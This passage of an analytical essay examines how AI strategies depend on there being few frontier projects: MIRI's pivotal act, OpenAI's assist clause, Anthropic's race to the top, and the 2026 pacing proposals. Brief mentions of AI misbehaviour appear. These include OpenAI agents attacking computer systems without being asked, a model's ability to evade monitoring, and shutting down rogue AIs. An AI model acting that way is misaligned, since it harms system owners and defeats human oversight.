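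The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the model, "enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success, and a plan to shut everyone else down should increase it. Suppose there are ten teams, none knows who is ahead, and the highest possible capability, µ, is 4. If enmity rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1, the safety level teams choose falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. If µ is 10, capability matters much more than cutting corners, and all ten teams take full precautions at either level of enmity. Critch's objection is therefore strongest when projects are close together, which is also when a pivotal act is least likely to work.

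In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepted that humanity might need to change course, but proposed doing so through many acts by many people and institutions instead of one act by one team. This takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. For instance, a company that develops surprising abilities on the way to AGI could demonstrate them to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help get regulations adopted. Critch also suggested that if humanity needs the means to shut down an out-of-control AI in an emergency, humanity at large should develop it.

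Yudkowsky called that last idea "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to first get gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) banned, which he considered vastly simpler. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the same comparison in more detail. He pointed out that governments still haven't banned these experiments, even though there are already ideas for regulating them and frightening demonstrations of what they can do, and no enormous industry depends on them. Critch objected that Wentworth was ignoring the harm that intending a unilateral act does before anyone carries it out. Wentworth replied that aiming for such an act made success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for other people's reactions. That would be an increase of more than a hundredfold, which is possible only if the shared approach has less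 than a 1% chance of success.

Yudkowsky also denied that sharing the work would make it gentler. One of Critch's examples was a far more secure internet that could physically shut down rogue AIs. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about disabling chips because he wanted to be frank about how frightening any adequate measure would be. This is a fair reply to Critch's example, but it doesn't show that rivals would react as badly to a system their own governments had helped design.

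Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to become ashamed of discussing pivotal acts, in case one turned out to be necessary. He also worried that extra steps would slow the most careful projects and let careless ones overtake them. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. He thought the two sides disagreed mainly because one expected AI to improve smoothly and the other expected abrupt changes.

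Scott Alexander suggested, as a compromise, that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act was probably a bad idea, but that a good team that found itself able to commit one should do so. A team able to destroy all competing projects would also have learned that takeoff was fast, that others were probably close behind, and that regulation hadn't been enough. He didn't think this norm would speed up the race, because good people should be equally happy for another good team to act. But this works only if the teams can recognise one another as good. Ten companies competing for the same customers and staff, some of them in rival countries, probably can't. Alexander also asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to misjudge the risk systematically. The unilateralist's curse is one such reason, because the first team to act will often be the one that most overestimates the safety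 of its AI.

### How much time an act would buy

Wei Dai objected more simply to the example of disabling chips, saying that everyone would start building new ones the next day. A reader of Critch's first essay added that every government would then regard the team as an enemy. The team would have to be able to defeat all their armed forces to survive, and it would more or less have to become a world government to prevent another race. The reader doubted that an AI that could do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully friendly one. If that doubt was right, MIRI gained little by switching to a limited AI.

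The usual answer is that an act isn't pivotal if it lets people rebuild. This is true by definition, but it means a pivotal act has to include years of enforcement, a much bigger task than a single strike.

A temporary act could even make the next race more sudden. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. If research on algorithms continued at that rate during a four-year shortage of chips, each chip at the end could do the work of about 61 at the start. Research would probably be slower without chips for experiments, but even at half the annual rate (a factor of 1.7 a year), each chip could do the work of about eight. The projects that recovered first would have a hardware overhang and strong reason to hide their work.

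In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about it. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that a pivotal act was still necessary but that he saw no realistic way to achieve one. In 2023, MIRI turned to policy and public communication and began seeking an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had hoped for this change, reasoning that AI development has to slow down if alignment research can't speed up, but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could do policy and communication work. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI would be an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed it this decade.

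In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy. A halt that major governments enforced on everybody else would be closer to a majoritarian strategy, since it could work even if a few projects were unwilling. It wouldn't need a leading project, careful or not, but it would need the controllable-set version of the assumption, because governments would have to find and stop every project capable of building advanced AI.

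## The OpenAI Charter's promise to assist another project

In April 2018, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles about a page long. It includes a promise, which researchers call the assist clause, about what OpenAI would do if it fell behind another project. MIRI's plans had dealt with what a careful project should do if it was ahead. OpenAI wrote that it worried the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

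### What the wording leaves open

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether a project is value-aligned, so presumably OpenAI would. It would be deciding whether a competitor was good enough to justify giving up its own chance of building AGI, and the more money it had raised, the harder it would be to say yes. "Value-aligned" probably means sharing OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, a goal almost any AI company would claim to have.

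Judging how close a project is to AGI is harder still. OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a draft that Altman sent to Musk on 2 April 2018, the definition covered only creative work, so a machine that could design a van but not drive one might have met the draft definition but not the final one. Even with a settled definition, OpenAI would have to estimate from outside whether a project had a better-than-even chance of building AGI. The project's own staff are best placed to judge this, but they may exaggerate to attract investors, or keep quiet so that nobody steals their work.

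"Success" could mean building AGI within two years, or building it before anyone else does. The difference hardly matters if one competitor is far ahead, but if several are level, whether the promise ever applies depends on which meaning is used.

OpenAI didn't specify what assisting would involve, either. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a legal analysis of the clause, lists several options. The assisting company could do joint research with the leading project, set up a joint venture or merge with it. It could also help without any contact, by slowing its own work (even by dismissing staff) or by moving people to safety research. For OpenAI's investors, these options range from a change of priorities to the end of the company.

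OpenAI promises to assist "this project", in the singular. If two projects qualified, OpenAI could help one, which would give it a large influence over which one won, or help both, which would leave them racing each other. If the closest project were careless, the next one careful and OpenAI third, OpenAI could help the careful project, but the careless one would still be ahead. If the only project ahead of OpenAI is careless, the promise does not apply, and OpenAI's fear of a careless winner gives it a reason to go faster.

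Between them, the parts of the promise rely on all five versions of the few-projects assumption.

| Part of the promise | What it takes for granted | Version of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A late race would leave no time for safety | The race is safer with one competitor fewer | Fewer is better |
| Another project is close to AGI before OpenAI is | One project is recognisably in front | Single leader |
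| That project is value-aligned and safety-conscious | OpenAI can find the project and learn how its leaders think | Controllable set |
| OpenAI stops competing | OpenAI is a large part of the competition | Few at first |
| OpenAI assists | Nobody else catches up while the project works on safety | Lasting barrier, but only for as long as the safety work takes |

### Two, five and twenty projects

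The clause is easiest to apply when one project is far ahead, and harder to apply when none is. In a hypothetical case of the second kind, every project, including OpenAI, would finish at a random time in the next two years. If OpenAI stopped its own work to help one of the others, that project would finish four months sooner.

The last two rows of the table come from the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. These rows cover the case where nobody knows any team's capability, with enmity and the highest possible capability both set to 1. In the model, a team with no rivals takes full precautions, which always work.

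| | Two projects | Five projects | Twenty projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with a better-than-even chance of building AGI in two years | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Each rival's chance of building it first | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the project OpenAI helps finishes first | 100% | 42% | 22% |
| Chance of disaster if OpenAI keeps racing | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of disaster if OpenAI stops | 0% | 75% | 94.7% |

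When projects are equally matched, whether the clause applies depends on how OpenAI reads "success". If success means building AGI at all, every rival meets the suggested trigger at the same time, and OpenAI has to choose among as many as nineteen. If it means building AGI first, no rival meets the trigger, because each project has at most a 50% chance, even when there are only two. OpenAI could also point out that no rival in this example comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

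With two projects, there is a large benefit if OpenAI stops. With five, the benefit comes mainly from the four months that OpenAI's help adds to one project's lead, and even with that help, the project has a 58% chance of not finishing first. With twenty, OpenAI's withdrawal makes almost no difference to the race.

Even if every project made the same promise, two that were equally advanced would each have to decide which of them was ahead. Each would know about its own unreleased work but could only guess at the other's, so each would tend to think that it was ahead and that the other should stop. If each instead thought the other was ahead, which is unlikely, both would stop.

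### Why competition law gets in the way

Competition law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to stop competing. The European Union's main rule, Article 101(1), applies to agreements between companies, so Hua and Belfield concluded that it probably didn't cover OpenAI's promise as long as OpenAI really had made the promise alone. If other companies published matching promises, regulators might treat the announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. In 2016, the European Commission took the preliminary view that shipping companies could break the rule just by publicly announcing future price rises. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause, which makes it hard for the promise to become an industry norm.

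Carrying out the promise could be a separate breach of competition law. On their analysis, joint research is most likely to be illegal when both companies could have built the technology alone, they are fairly near to launching it, and nobody else is a serious competitor. These conditions fit the two-project case well, which is where the clause would do the most good. The companies could ask for an exemption, but they would have to show that racing makes AI less safe, whereas competition lawyers generally expect it to make products better. They would also have to show that milder measures, such as audits, wouldn't work as well.

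Hua and Belfield recommended that companies start cooperating as early as possible, with enough taking part to calm the race and enough left out to keep the market competitive. OpenAI's suggested trigger is late by that standard. Hua and Belfield thought the safest way for the follower to assist was to continue its AI work but shift it towards safety. A follower that decided to do this on its own might not need an exemption.

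These worries persisted seven years after the Charter. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which quotes the clause, describes concern inside the leading companies that working together would lead regulators to act against them, and notes that Anthropic had asked for official guidance on what the companies may do.

### Where the promise came from

OpenAI's founders feared the leading AI project, which in 2015 was Google's. Musk later told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. But in the founders' early emails, Greg Brockman also hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

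By September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were also afraid of what OpenAI might become. They were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company in which he wanted a majority of the equity and control at the start. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and reported to Musk on the talks, noted that the two insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis might create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

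That email is about who controls one company and doesn't mention assisting another project. It does show that, seven months before the Charter, two of OpenAI's leaders believed whoever ran the first successful AGI project might end up with power over everyone. This is a very strong form of the single-leader version, and it is hard to reconcile with the assist clause. Helping the leading project increases its lead, so if the person in charge might become a dictator, OpenAI's help makes that more likely. In 2018 DeepMind was the project most likely to be ahead. Unless the founders had changed their minds about Hassabis, the "value-aligned" condition let them withhold help in the case they were most likely to face.

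The clause has no single known author. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it had refined its strategy over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, is the person most closely associated with the clause. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker* drew partly on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, the notes show that he argued for including the clause. This is his own account, and he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, but his behaviour in 2019 supports it.

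Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, had a chance to comment on the draft. He answered within an hour: "Sounds fine".

The finished Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This is compatible with the promise to assist another project, since a project can try to lead and still stop competing if it fails. But a project that keeps up with the leaders will rarely be so clearly behind that it has to acknowledge having failed.

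### Microsoft's power to block a merger

For a few months in 2019, OpenAI made its promise more definite. In March, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP, the new company that would take investors' money and limit their returns. In the draft, OpenAI explained the Charter as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". The Charter itself does not mention a merger. Investors and employees would also sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests.

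Then Microsoft negotiated its first investment. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes *The New Yorker*'s account of the deal. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep the clause, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman told the magazine that he doesn't remember this.

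Amodei described the conversation in detail, while Altman didn't remember it and offered no competing account. That makes Amodei's version more likely, though Altman could honestly have forgotten a dispute that Amodei has been angry about for seven years. Amodei's version also doesn't show that Microsoft was targeting the clause, because large investors often want a say over whether a company they have funded is absorbed by another.

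How much the provision mattered depends on what assisting meant. OpenAI could still have stopped training large models and put its staff on safety research without a merger. But after March 2019 it publicly explained the clause as meaning that it would merge, and it couldn't promise a merger that required its biggest investor's permission. Amodei's figure of eighty per cent shows that he thought most of the Charter's value was in those two sentences.

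Amodei had fought hardest for the promise to reduce the number of competitors, but he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded a new competitor, Anthropic. They had other disagreements with Altman, so the clause can't fully explain their departure.

### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI was still citing the clause in February 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented it, alongside the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that gave the company the right incentives. The document summarised the clause as a commitment to assist other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them", which sounds more like research cooperation than giving up its own project.

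As far as is known, OpenAI came closest to merging with a competitor in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. During the crisis, Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board had approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. She wrote that the idea didn't get very far.

Sutskever, who was on the board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to The Information. Marketing AI Institute reported that he blamed "practical obstacles" for the collapse of the talks, and guessed that these involved both companies' agreements with investors. Sutskever also testified that other board members were a lot more supportive of the merger, and said Helen Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed his account after the deposition came out. The talks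 evidently took place and ended quickly, but it is still disputed who wanted them.

A merger under Amodei would have looked a little like the assist clause, since OpenAI would have handed control to the head of a safety-minded competitor. But Anthropic wasn't ahead of OpenAI, and the board was looking for a chief executive. The episode is better evidence of how hard such a merger would be. It failed within days, even though OpenAI had no settled leader and its board was willing to talk. If Microsoft still had the power that Amodei described, it could have stopped the merger even if everyone else had agreed.

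### New principles in 2026

In June 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". In a passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz suggest that this was arguably the moment, under the Charter, for OpenAI to stop competing and start working with others. This is only partly right, because the promise applies only if a project other than OpenAI gets close to AGI first. If takeoff had started, somebody was presumably close, but Altman didn't name another project.

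*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes a promise to stop competing. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Euronews (2026) reported the new principles as the end of the promise to step aside, and connected them with a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody would have the ring.

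Altman didn't withdraw the Charter, though, and it was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026 with the assist clause intact. But in a policy agenda dated 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guided its work, and linked to Altman's list. Altman had promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he left out the assist clause without saying why. Tech Brew reports that insiders told *The New Yorker* the Charter no longer guides what the company does.

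The new wording suits a field with more competitors. OpenAI can collaborate with several other projects without deciding which one is ahead or picking one to help. The wording also allows OpenAI to hold back its own work when it is the leader, a case the assist clause doesn't cover. But Altman didn't specify a trigger or commit OpenAI to anything definite, so a broken promise would be even harder to prove. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared limits on AI in November 2026, says competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", whereas the Charter treated it mainly as a danger.

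### A serious device or an empty promise

One reason to take the clause seriously is that in 2018 OpenAI's founders saw one competitor that mattered, Google, which owned DeepMind. With only two or three projects in the race, one of them stopping could end it or nearly end it. Leaving the details to later agreements was also reasonable, because nobody could have written exact criteria for a technology that might be decades away. Amodei made the clause his first demand, which suggests he didn't think it was empty.

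A promise like this might also help before anyone has to keep it. If two teams in the race model trusted each other's promises enough to lower their enmity from 1 to 0.5, both would take full precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero without either team stopping. With five teams, the same change would reduce the chance only from 80% to 60%. These reductions also require every team's enmity to fall, and OpenAI could make the promise only for itself.

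The case against the promise is that OpenAI could always find a reason not to act on it. It could decide that the competitor wasn't value-aligned, wasn't close enough or wasn't ahead, and the Charter gave only an example of what a typical triggering condition "might be". The March 2019 agreements put the Charter above investors' returns, but OpenAI's board would have had to decide when the promise applied. Within months, by Amodei's account, the company had given an investor the power to block the fullest way of keeping the promise.

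Both readings are probably right about different periods. Some of the people who wrote the clause meant it, and until the middle of 2019 OpenAI was telling investors that the clause might cost them everything. After the Microsoft deal, it is hard to see how the promise could have bound the company against its wishes. A binding promise would have required an outside judge, a published method for estimating how close a competitor was, a rule for ties, and investors' advance consent to whatever form of help OpenAI chose. Even then, it would have covered only a competitor that OpenAI's leaders were willing to lose to.

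## Company strategies that needed few projects

OpenAI's promise to assist another project applied only if OpenAI fell behind. Most other strategies from the same period were for people who expected to be in the lead, or close to someone who was. For four of these strategies, the table shows which version of the few-projects assumption each one needs, what happens to it as the number of capable projects rises from 3 to 10 to 100, and how useful it would still be if the assumption were false.

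| Strategy | Version it needs | With 3, 10 and 100 capable projects | Value if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a careful company at the frontier | Few at first, plus a lasting barrier in Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors | The company's own care matters a lot with 3 and hardly at all with 100 | Some, if rivals copy its safety methods |
| Put people and money inside the leading laboratories | Controllable set | A donor can reach 3, some of 10 and very few of 100 | Good, for research that anyone can use |
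| Hold back research and guard models | Few at first | One careless project can undo it, and among 100 there will almost certainly be one | Some months of delay |
| Agree on limits with other companies | Few at first and controllable set | Feasible with 3, hard with 10, hopeless with 100 unless governments enforce it | Little for limits on speed, more for shared tests |

### A careful company at the frontier

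Anthropic argued in a March 2023 essay that the worst safety problems might appear only in systems near human ability, and that researchers could make little progress on those problems without studying such systems. Some of its safety methods also worked only on large models. A company with a leading model would also have more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

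None of this requires a single winner. A team needs a large budget to study the largest models, which fits the version of the assumption in which only a few projects can build advanced AI at first. But what the team learns could help other developers whether there are two of them or a hundred.

A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had made a much bolder claim in a pitch to investors. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion, and it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This is the lasting-barrier version of the assumption, with a few companies past the barrier. People raising money have reason to exaggerate, so the pitch is weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders believed.

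The prediction hasn't come true so far. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It could still come true. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. At that pace, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate. But Amodei describes the speed-up as industry-wide, which would leave the gap in months about the same.

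Amodei (2026) now gives a different case for the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". He describes Anthropic's plan as a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure makes others adopt them. He denies that the plan is to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. As an example of the "Race to the Top", he says that when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

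The two arguments depend very differently on the number of projects. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, suggested for illustration that things might have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. The table applies those figures to a field with one careful company, where every project is equally likely to finish first. Without the careful company, the chance of a good outcome is 60%. The last row is for the case where the careful company's example also raises each rival's figure from 60% to 65%.

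| | 3 projects | 10 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the careful company is first | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| Improvement from its own care | 6.7 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Improvement if rivals also copy it | 10 points | 6.5 points | 5.2 points |

With a hundred projects, nearly all the benefit comes from copying. Five points is probably too high an estimate in that case, since a small laboratory that recruits from a different pool would never hear from Anthropic's new staff. Anthropic could also do net harm by making every project hurry. If its presence lowers every project's chance of success by three points, the benefit of its own care outweighs that loss with three projects but not with ten.

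The critics worry mainly about that possible harm. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They included Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. Soares and Verdon want opposite things for the field, so the signatures show wide distrust of one company trying to build self-improving AI first, but not agreement on how many companies there should be.

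Amodei accepts part of the charge, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (the "thezvi" who summarised the Microsoft deal) responds that if a company can set norms from second place, it has less excuse for accelerating the race to superintelligence. He thinks this applies especially to Anthropic, whose standards he considers "woefully inadequate". Amodei could reply that rivals copy successful companies, which justifies staying close to the front but is a weak reason for being first.

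### Influence from inside

Donors and researchers who didn't want to start a company could try to influence an existing one. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI was worth nearly as much each year as OpenAI had spent in all of 2016. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI two years later, putting in $1 billion. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, about 2,700 times the 2017 grant. Expensive computing limits the number of projects, but it also makes it harder for a donor to influence any of them. Even in 2017, a donor dividing $30 million equally could have given $10 million each to three projects, $3 million each to ten or only $300,000 each to a hundred.

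The board seat outlasted the funding. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors removed Altman. Over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. People concerned about safety had the formal power to dismiss the head of the leading project but couldn't make the dismissal last. The controllable-set version of the assumption therefore requires more than knowing who the leaders are and having a vote.

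Employing safety researchers had mixed results. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

The research itself has spread much further. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Every leading developer now uses a method derived from it. It could have spread just as well among a hundred developers, so this part of the strategy depends least on the assumption that there would be only a few. But the method also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for,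 so it probably attracted more competitors.

In a series of essays from 2022, Karnofsky imagined that transformative AI was about to arrive, built with methods much like those of the day. He asked what a fictional company called Magma should do if it was likely to get there first. Magma has a lead of months, which it can spend testing its AI, protecting it from thieves, and using it for alignment research and for defences that other people can use. Karnofsky also invented an international agency that could monitor everyone else.

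The scenarios depend on one project being far enough ahead to have time to spare. This is the single-leader version of the assumption, although Magma's lead doesn't have to be big enough for it to rule the world. If each project finishes at a random time within the same two years, the first finishes at least six months before the second in 42% of cases with three projects, 5.6% with ten, and almost none with a hundred.

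In 2023 Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic two years later, listed four ways to reduce the risk: alignment research, information security, standards backed by monitoring, and a successful, careful AI company like Magma. Standards can help when no company has a lead. The danger in the Magma story is that any company can cast itself as Magma and treat staying ahead as a safety measure, without ever deciding that it is time to slow down.

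### Withholding research and guarding models

A company that is ahead can try to keep its knowledge from spreading. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion connections, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. That August, two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy, which cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

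The restraint delayed others by about six months. Cost alone would not have held people back for long, because in 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672. The students' copy had cost about 74 times as much.

OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4 in March 2023, including its size, its data and the computing it used, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Google had a comparable model within a year, and in July 2024 Meta published the weights, or parameters, of another. The first free equivalent came about 16 months after GPT-4, delayed by both secrecy and a much higher cost. Secrecy doesn't explain the whole delay, because Meta would have needed time and chips in any case.

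Withholding a paper fails if any other project that has made the same discovery publishes it, while guarding a model fails only if somebody leaks or steals it. Meta gave selected researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. If each project had an independent 10% chance of having its weights leaked or stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one such loss would be 27% with three projects, 65% with ten, and above 99.9% with a hundred.

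Guarding model weights is still worthwhile when many projects are building advanced AI, because it delays the day a criminal first gets a dangerous model. This helps the world more than it helps the company keep its lead, since another project may catch up through its own research. Amodei gave security as one of the two main purposes of the training delay he announced in November 2026.

Companies have begun to relax their secrecy about how fast they are progressing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores showing how well its models predict text. He acknowledged that the scores give competitors "a clearer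 picture of where we stand", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks, but companies can't keep an agreement to slow down if none of them can tell how fast the others are going.

### From seven signatories to six

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased weights. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following year.

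In September 2026 President Trump hosted six companies for a new accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitments are again voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

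The similar totals make the field look more stable than it was. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on both lists. Inflection stopped being a serious competitor within eight months of signing, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Neither list includes a Chinese developer, so even in 2026 the companies that an American president could invite to one meeting were only part of the controllable set.

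Sixteen companies could accept the 2023 commitments because the commitments required little of them. Testing a model before release barely slows a company down, and is useful even if a competitor doesn't do it. A promise to stop improving models is a large sacrifice, and loses most of its value if one strong competitor carries on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such a decision to the industry at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, and asks why it should help to set the rules.

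### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had just attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

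On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on further models. He wanted a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that the rules had to apply to all the laboratories so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind, and said it had paused work on its own most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives didn't say where the first limit should be,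 who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text. This loss comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but thought that loss alone would make a poor limit.

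A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would stop the weaker model first. A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misbehaviour. He would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could use the waiting time to find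 better training methods.

Three companies that know one another's work well might settle such questions in a few meetings, but with a hundred companies, each would need its own team of inspectors, and the least honest would gain the most from a measure that is easy to manipulate.

### What a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days for Anthropic's six-week training delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is presumably small because research continues in the meantime, so the company starts the delayed run with better methods. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That may be true for sales, but if Lifland is right, Anthropic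 has given up very little of its research lead.

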